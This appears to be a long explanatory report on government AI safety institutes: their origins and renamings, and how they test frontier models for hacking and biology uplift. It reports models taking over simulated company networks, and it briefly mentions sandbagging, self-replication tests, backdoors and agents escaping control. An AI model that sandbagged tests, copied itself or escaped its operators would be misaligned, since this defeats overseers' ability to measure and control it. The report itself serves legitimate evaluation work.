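# How governments study the dangers of powerful AI models, and whether publicly funded risk research can keep pace

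## Which public bodies study the dangers of AI models, and why were they created?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangers and research those dangers. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia followed, and the European Union gave similar work to an office that also enforces its AI law. Some have since dropped "safety" from their names. Most of them cannot compel a company to do anything. They hire scientists, agree with developers on access to models, run tests, and report their findings to ministers, the companies and sometimes the public.

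### Frontier models and their dangers

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust by training the programs on vast amounts of text, images and code. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time. Its dangers can't be inferred from its intended use, because the same model that drafts a letter can also write software or answer questions about toxins.

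An ability that only a handful of companies control may also become free to download within months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of leading models and found that two recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them.

Governments worry most openly about misuse. The US counterpart of AISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. Its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In computer security, the fear is that a model could find and exploit software flaws, letting unskilled people carry out attacks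 and skilled people attack faster. In biology and chemistry, the fear is that a model could coach someone through steps that used to take years of training. Testers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it.

Misuse is hard to measure in chemistry because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same procedure can serve a drug developer or a poisoner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI built with the US center. It has 600 realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous, whereas earlier tests relied on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the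 risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

Another worry is that a model might act against the wishes of the people operating it. This has become more pressing as companies deploy models as agents, which carry out many steps on their own using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), lists a test for early signs of self-replication (a model copying itself onto other machines) and experiments in detecting sandbagging, where a model performs worse under test than it can. A tester who misses sandbagging will underrate every other danger as well. By November 2026 these concerns had spread beyond the laboratory, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported growing public anxiety over accounts of agents that had escaped their makers' control.

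Harm to society is the loosest category, covering damage that builds up across millions of ordinary conversations without an attacker. AISI has studied how chatbots persuade people on political and other issues in an experiment with over 76,000 participants. Beaumont also mentions joint work with Google DeepMind on how AI affects users' emotional lives and the economy. The US center's tasks include nothing of this sort, but it has its own concern with foreign technology. Its staff look for security holes in the models of US adversaries, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that only a particular input triggers.

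### Testing, research, guidance and regulation

ABC News draws a useful comparison with car safety. In the US, a single agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crashes cars with dummies inside, analyzes and publishes the data, and sets standards that every manufacturer has to meet. For AI, most governments have created only a body that does the testing, and the body that writes binding rules is either separate or does not exist.

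Testing, which specialists usually call evaluation, produces findings about a particular model. For example, the US center assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, when it was released in June 2026. Research addresses questions that stay relevant from one model to the next, such as what makes a chatbot persuasive or how a tester could catch sandbagging. Guidance describes good practice, but nobody is obliged to follow it. NIST is accepting public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft recommended practices for measuring uplift. Of these activities, only regulation carries penalties.

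The boundary between guidance and regulation is less sharp than this suggests. A voluntary standard can later become a requirement if a legislature copies it into law or large customers insist on it. Still, nearly all the bodies described here can only publish advice, so they depend on goodwill in a way that a regulator does not.

### Why governments wanted testers of their own

The argument for these bodies is that developers know more about their models than governments do. A developer sees what a new model can do months before anyone else. It can run versions without safeguards, look through records of how the model behaved in training, and decide which results to publish. A government that relies on published material learns only what the developer chose to tell it, usually after the product is on sale. Yet if the model helps someone shut down a hospital network, public authorities have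 to deal with the consequences.

In a speech in October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies building it, and that they should not be left to mark their own homework. Even honest companies have commercial reasons to play down some risks and occasionally to play up others, since a frightening model can also seem impressive. An official without technical staff cannot tell whether a company is understating or overstating a risk.

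Sunak also argued that only governments can properly judge threats to national security. Some tests require secret knowledge. If a model gives plausible instructions for part of a weapon, someone has to judge whether they would work, and for nuclear weapons in particular, secrecy laws restrict what the people who know can say. The US Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default, so a company cannot simply hire a consultant to write out the correct answers. Officials with security clearance can run the test and tell the company how serious the problem is without revealing why.

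In the United States, under NIST's mandate, the center is to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Most of the classified expertise therefore lies with those partners, and much of the center's value depends on how well it can draw on them.

Another reason for a government to have its own tests is that models learn from the internet, including widely circulated test questions, so a good score on a public test may reflect familiarity with the questions. Max Fenkell, who heads policy at Scale, told FedScoop that this was why the DualChem questions had to be new to every model.

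The gap in knowledge between companies and the state is a good reason for the state to have people who understand frontier models and can examine them. It doesn't follow that those people must work inside a ministry or have legal powers. Under the DualChem arrangement, a private firm already does part of the work. The government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale supplied the skill in building tests, while Fenkell thinks officials must interpret the results and make the policy. An institute that can examine a model only when its developer agrees narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the company still controls access to the information.

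Even so, the national security version of the argument has survived a change of government, though the new administration dropped much else. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but also accepts that advanced AI raises new national security considerations that require coordinated action across federal agencies.

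### From Bletchley to "super intelligence"

The UK moved first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that June, and by September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the same summit, a smaller group of governments and leading companies agreed that states should help test new models before release, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

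AISI calls itself the first state-backed organization dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November, a day before Britain launched AISI, but the UK already had a working taskforce and the US had not yet appointed a director. The US institute became part of NIST. It grew out of the approach President Joe Biden's administration had taken, under which leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with the government and follow its testing guidelines.

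Others followed within about a year. The European Commission created its AI Office early in 2024. Japan opened an institute that February, Singapore gave the role to an existing university center in May, and Canada and South Korea launched theirs in November. That same month, ten founding members, including France and Kenya, held the first meeting of an international network of institutes in San Francisco. Australia announced its institute only in November 2025.

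In February 2025, days after the UK and the US declined to sign the declaration of a summit in Paris, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Beaumont describes the result as "a clearer, more focused remit". The remit narrowed only partly, since Beaumont's account of the year the name changed still includes the persuasion study and the research on economic effects. The international network has since dropped "safety" from its name as well, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

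On 3 June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that sounded bigger than it was. In the Commerce Department's statement, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute never had the power to limit anyone. FedScoop judged at the time that its main role looked more or less the same, and NIST (2025) announced that the center would stay within the agency.

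On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of the same day confirms the signing. The order, which Hendrix (2026) quotes at length in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, changes only terminology. It tells the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", to the extent that the law permits. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Most researchers use "super intelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, so the term means something different in American official documents.

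NIST complied within a day. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page first posted that year, is marked as updated on 30 September 2026, though it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under the new heading. The center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The center was therefore probably renamed in the two weeks after the signing, most likely under the order on terminology, which the Commerce Department could apply to one of its own units without asking Congress.

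The center had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to establish it in law. The bill would also have renamed it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The new name does not seem to have brought new duties either. In June 2025 the Commerce Department described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. NIST now describes CAISSI the same way, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center's place in the government may matter more. It is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but Reuters, citing the news site The Information, wrote in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White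 House. ABC News reported in November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Who does what in 2026

The bodies have similar names but rather different jobs. The table gives the year each body was launched or, for Australia's, the year it was announced.

| Body | Parent body | Main task | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
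| AI Security Institute (UK, 2023) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests frontier models; studies safeguards and control; funds outside research | None; access is voluntary |
| CAISSI (US, 2023) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Tests for national security risks; assesses foreign models; drafts voluntary guidelines | None; access is voluntary |
| European AI Office (2024) | European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek restrictions or fines |
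| Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Writes guides to evaluation; works on standards | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute (2024) | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Researches testing methods and safer model design | None |
| Korea AI Safety Institute (2024) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Evaluates risks; supports policy | None; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
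| Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024) | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Funds and carries out safety research | None |
| Australian AI Safety Institute (2025) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Monitors and tests models; advises ministers and regulators | None; existing regulators enforce the law |

Unlike the other bodies, the European AI Office is a department of the Commission rather than a research institute. It works under a statute that applies to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever that company is based. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. South Korea has the most similar arrangement. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis, but the ministry keeps the power to investigate and penalize.

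Canada's institute works largely through the research charity CIFAR and the National Research Council, so it resembles a funding program more than a test laboratory. Its abbreviation is CAISI, which the American center also used until this autumn, but the two have no organizational connection.

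## How does a government institute test a model for dangerous abilities?

An institute tests a model for a dangerous ability by giving it tasks that stand in for the danger, running it on them many times, and working out why it succeeded or failed. AISI has described its methods in the most detail, and one of its tests, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, illustrates most of these steps.

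### Choosing a model and a threat

No institute can test every model. AISI chose models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). It used the computing power spent on training as a rough guide, and accepted that this could miss other risky systems. Some models need retesting because developers add tools such as web search after release, and outsiders find better ways to use a model's existing abilities.

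Testers then have to decide which harm they are worried about, who would cause it and which abilities would help. AISI calls this risk modeling, and it affects the details of a test. If testers are worried about an inexperienced attacker, they should use prompts that such a person would write, perhaps taken from recorded conversations. If they are worried about a well-funded group, they should work harder to get the best performance out of the model.

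The Last Ones is a simulated company network, which specialists call a range. The imagined attacker has already got into the network and wants to control all of it. The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around to full takeover, and the range covers four subnets (separate sections of a network) and about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a Chinese model.

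Developers often give testers access to a model only shortly before its release, so AISI staff prepare as much as they can beforehand. They write down the tasks, the scoring rules and the kinds of claim they expect to make, and even draft the report. This saves time and also makes it harder to pick whichever method gives the most striking result.

### What each type of test can show

Written questions are the cheapest test. AISI asks a model open-ended questions and has another model grade the answers, using marking schemes written by subject experts. Staff compare the grader's scores with those of human experts. Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark but reveal less about what a model can do. Question sets can cover many topics in a few days, but a model that describes a laboratory procedure well may still be little help to someone carrying it out. AISI therefore advises against drawing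 strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

Evaluators can keep test questions private so that models won't have seen them before. In July 2026, NIST launched an AI Technology Evaluation that grades models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Short hacking challenges test what a model can do as well as what it knows. In a "capture the flag" challenge, an agent has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which a program can check automatically. AISI has about 70 of these challenges. The easiest are suited to a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, and the hardest need deep knowledge of computer security. Each tests a narrow skill, such as working out how a program functions without seeing its source code.

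For AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, staff timed human experts on over a third of the challenges and used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. This lets them express a model's score as a length of time. For example, one model would have an 80% chance of succeeding at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

Real attacks combine dozens of such steps, and an agent that can do each one may still fail to complete the whole sequence. A range tests whether it can. The score on The Last Ones is the number of steps completed, so testers can see how close models are to a full takeover before any achieves one.

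AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that nobody defends the range's network and that the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The designers also made sure there is always a way through. A model that finishes the range can probably take over a small, badly defended network once someone has given it access, but the result doesn't show how it would do against a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

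Failure can be harder to interpret. The Mythos Preview model failed on Cooling Tower, another AISI range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computing, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

Institutes also set agents long tasks unrelated to hacking, such as writing software, running machine-learning projects or planning laboratory work. These tasks show whether a model can keep working for hours and recover from its own mistakes, which matters if the worry is an agent that acts without supervision. AISI compares models with PhD-level scientists on some chemistry and biology tasks. Building long tasks and measuring how long people take to do them is expensive, so testers have few of them. Only six challenges in AISI's narrow hacking suite would take an expert eight hours or more.

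Experts can also question a model freely, working through the steps of a particular crime or starting from a broad goal and seeing how far the model gets. They find things a fixed test would miss, but they usually try each scenario only once.

In 2024, AISI planned to start with quick automated tests and go further only if the results were worrying. The automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result would lead to another week or two of tests tailored to the model. A large jump in ability would lead to several weeks of expert work, possibly including a trial with people. This plan depends on the automated tests rarely missing dangerous abilities, and AISI acknowledged that it didn't yet know how often they missed them.

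### Access with and without safeguards

A model that refuses to help with a hacking task may still be able to do it, so AISI asks developers for a "helpful only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also asks for the version that will go on sale, control over the filters around it, and a way to train the model further. Talking with the developer's staff also helps, because they know how to get good results from the model and can share their own test scores.

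Because developers trust the institute as a tester, it can switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The results then describe a version of the model that the public can't use, but they are still useful because they show how dangerous the model could be if the safeguards failed or someone stole it.

Without a developer's cooperation, testers are limited to the access they can get. When UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than for other models.

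Tests of safeguards use the version of the model with its protections switched on, to find out how hard it would be for a determined person to get harmful help anyway. Testers can measure the share of harmful requests the model answers, how useful the answers are, and how many hours of expert work it takes to get them. A safeguard that withstands days of expert effort is more reassuring than one that fails in minutes, but it may still be breakable. A weak model with no safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong model with mediocre ones, so testers need to measure ability and protection separately.

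### Getting the best out of a model

Testers can easily underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or confusing instructions. To avoid this, they try different prompts and settings, give the model software tools, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. This work is called elicitation. Doing it on the tasks later used for scoring would make the score too high, so AISI keeps separate tasks for practice.

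US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described this process in their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model before its release. (US AISI was the American center's name at the time.) Staff first ran the tests on practice tasks, looked for faults that had held the model back, and adjusted the prompts and software. They then ran the full set, found remaining faults, returned to the practice tasks to fix them, and ran the full set again. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They still expected users to find techniques the testers had missed.

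In these tests, the model works as an agent in a loop. The testing software sends it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it has done so far. The model replies with a command, which the software runs on an isolated computer. The software then adds the output to the record, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or uses up its budget.

On The Last Ones, the budget is 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and both kinds count toward the budget. The record can grow too long for a model to take in, so the software may replace the older part with a summary. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. The size of the budget can determine whether a model finishes the range. In AISI's *More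 compute, more capability*, no model did so on less than 30 million tokens.

### Inspect and related tools

AISI runs this loop with Inspect, a software toolkit it made public in 2024. Inspect gives a model its tasks and tools, keeps a detailed log and calculates the scores, so another team can repeat the same test on a different model. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, holds over 200 ready-made tests. The US center also runs its evaluations on Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, built its own platform on it, and another private evaluator, Apollo Research, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, according to AISI.

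AISI's Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit helps testers run agents on isolated machines, where they can attempt to break into systems safely. But the institute's cyber tests used to allow agents onto the open internet, partly so that they could download tools. After an incident in July 2026, AISI began building tighter network controls into its test ranges and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access.

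### Reading the transcripts

A score shows how often an agent failed but not why. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers transcripts of 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking challenges by agents built on nine models, many of them as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its developer's misuse detector in 30%. Some gave up early, and two used their tools in fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to use one every turn. Counting all of these problems as lack of ability would have made the models look weaker than they were.

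Testers can't read thousands of novels' worth of transcripts between receiving a model and its release, so institutes use AI models for much of the reading. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains how to do this with Inspect Scout, a tool the institute built with the developer Meridian Labs. Testers first read some transcripts and decide what to look for, such as refusals, failed commands or signs that a model knows it is taking a test. They then write a "scanner" to search every transcript for it, and check a sample of its results against human judgments. AISI has since released another tool, Transect, which helps readers follow an agent's work and check interpretations of it against the transcript.

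The US center built a similar system on Inspect because it had tested too many models to search every transcript by hand for cheating, as CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains. Human experts still help judge whether a test resembles real work. In the o1 test, hacking specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA read transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were.

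### Ten attempts or a hundred?

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may finish a range on one attempt and fail on the next. The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The best estimate of its success rate is therefore 30%, but it might succeed once or five times in another ten attempts.

A confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could be. The Wilson interval, which works well for small numbers of attempts, covers every underlying success rate at which the observed result would not be surprising. If p is the share of successes, n the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

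(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this comes to 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. The simplest textbook formula gives a fairly similar range, 2% to 58%. But for a model that failed all ten times, the simple formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if ten failures proved that the model could never succeed.

| Completions | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval | Maximum tokens |
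|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% | 1 billion |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% | 1 billion |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% | 1 billion |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% | 10 billion |

A hundred attempts would cost ten times as much and give an interval a little over a third as wide. As a rough guide to cost, AISI reported that a model found a five-step attack on the institute's own research platform for under £150 in tokens. If an attempt on the range cost £150, ten would cost £1,500 and a hundred £15,000. That is affordable for one model, but testing several models on several ranges multiplies the cost. In the exercise that led to the July incident, AISI tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs. A hundred attempts for each pairing would have required 1,400 runs, costing £210,000 at £150 each, and taken much more time.

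Whether the extra attempts are worth running depends on the question. If attackers can try again, the relevant measure is whether the model succeeds at least once. A model with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of finishing at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and even with an 11% rate it has about a 69% chance. So 3 completions in 10 already suggest that a persistent attacker would get through this network. In the o1 test, the US and UK institutes reported both the average success rate on the American hacking challenges and the share of challenges the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

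Ten attempts are not enough to rank two models that are fairly close. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, but more than a third of the time, two equally capable models would differ by at least as much as the two versions did (Fisher's exact test). AISI had better evidence that the later version was stronger, because that version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do. The average number of steps completed also helps, because it uses more of the information in each attempt than pass or fail.

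Testers can save money by not running every task the same number of times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public question and writing tests, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. The savings would be smaller on a range that agents attempt only ten times. The tool is designed to be cautious about stopping when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single success may be the most important result in a test for dangerous abilities.

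These intervals cover luck on this particular network but not the choice of test, and another network might suit the model better or worse. To combine several tests into one score, UK AISI and CAISI use a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from school and university testing and accounts for how hard each task is. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance.

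### A trial with people

The tests described so far measure what a model can do. To measure uplift, or how much a model helps people, researchers give some people access to the model and compare them with people who don't have it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology. Most of its authors work at Active Site, a non-government research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

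The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but nobody taught them how to do the experiments.

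Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

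Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The Wilson confidence intervals, about 2% to 13% with AI and 3% to 15% without it, mostly overlap.

Some of the other results favored AI. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong.

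The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it may look, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate makes a very large benefit from these models unlikely, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

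The trial also left out several things that would matter in a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into a single project. They were beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same models. The trial didn't test the more capable models released since, specialized biology software, or agents that control laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

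The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, funded the trial along with Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The developers had an interest in a reassuring result, and staff from several of them helped with the design. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial and their statistical plan before they knew who had been in which group. These precautions make it hard to skew the main result in a funder's favor. The pooled analysis deserves more caution because the researchers decided on it afterward.

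### Reporting to the developer

Testers try to give the developer their findings in time to act on them. In the o1 test, US AISI and UK AISI shared their first results with OpenAI before the release. If a model complies with harmful requests, the developer can strengthen its safeguards, and the institute can test them again.

Both the institute and the developer have secrets to protect. The institute may have access to an unreleased product worth billions of dollars, so AISI uses code names for companies and tests and limits who can see the details. It also wants guarantees that developers won't keep logs of its tests, since a company with the questions could train a model to pass them. But the developer needs enough detail to trust a finding and fix the problem.

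US AISI and UK AISI published a technical report on o1 in December 2024 and warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. In October, AISI had written that the science was too new for its tests to certify that a model was safe. The institute was also still working out how to tell a company about a finding that might affect national security.

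## What have government tests found?

Government tests have found the fastest progress in hacking. In late 2023, the best AI models usually failed at tasks suited to a junior security worker. In November 2026, one model took over a fairly well-protected simulated company network on every attempt. Results for other dangers are more mixed. For example, models now outscore scientists on written biology questions, but it is less clear how much they help a beginner in a laboratory.

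Most of the published results come from AISI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of tests on more than 30 models. AISI did not name the models or their developers, so the figures show how fast the field was moving but not which products were risky. They cover models released up to October 2025, which makes them a useful baseline, although the hacking results are already badly out of date.

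### Hacking in 2026

In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, which suit someone with one to three years' experience. Two years later, the best models succeeded about half the time, and one had completed some expert-level tasks, which usually require at least ten years' experience. Models still mostly failed at long attacks. On one simulated network, they were getting better at finding the easiest of the first three flags but rarely found the other two.

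Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, did much better. AISI gave it five attempts at each expert-level task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and it succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished the same range in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. By late July, UK AISI and CAISI had counted four publicly released closed models that had finished the range, and the best succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts.

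The short tasks were also becoming too easy. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest ones every time on a small token budget, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. A later version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time on the small budget.

### The doubling time

AISI tracks progress with the "time horizon", the length, in expert working time, of the tasks a model can reliably complete. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it follows this formula:

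h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. Analysts estimate d by plotting the horizon of the best model at each date and fitting a curve. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/d, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, its new estimate, based on models released since late 2024, was 4.7 months. The difference compounds quickly. If the horizon starts at 16 minutes, as measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5, doubling every 8 months would bring it to about 45 minutes after one year and just over two hours after two. Doubling every 4.7 months would bring it to about an hour and a half after one year and nine hours after two.

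The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's tests of software engineering. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump, partly because its longest task would take an expert only 12 hours. AISI also kept token budgets low so that it could compare models over time, but low budgets understate what the newest models can do.

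The curve summarizes success on self-contained exercises, and AISI does not treat it as a forecast. A model's time horizon could double without doubling the damage it could do to a bank or a hospital.

### Zero Energy

AISI needed harder tests, so it built new ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design. Building and securing it took five months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way through.

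The institute tried three OpenAI models on the test with their hacking safeguards switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

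GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100%, so luck is a poor explanation for its result. The "five hours" in the headlines was its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared this with the five months it took to build the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. AISI has not published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy, so nobody can say how much faster the model was than a skilled team.

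The models' methods may matter more than their speed. AISI had left no route for them to find, so they had to discover weaknesses that the designers had missed. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both Astra models for hacking, the highest level in the company's risk framework. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

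However, AISI gave the models more access to the company's internal systems at the start than it had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as intruders already inside the network. The result is therefore better evidence about how they move through a network than about how they would break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

Zero Energy also had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection for long enough to do serious damage. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. As Thesis9 notes, this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure doesn't prove much either, because it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI describes the results as a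 lower bound on what the models can do.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The Astra models are closed, so OpenAI can filter requests and cut off customers who misuse them. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses that control, because anyone can run a copy privately and strip out its safeguards. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open models take to match closed ones.

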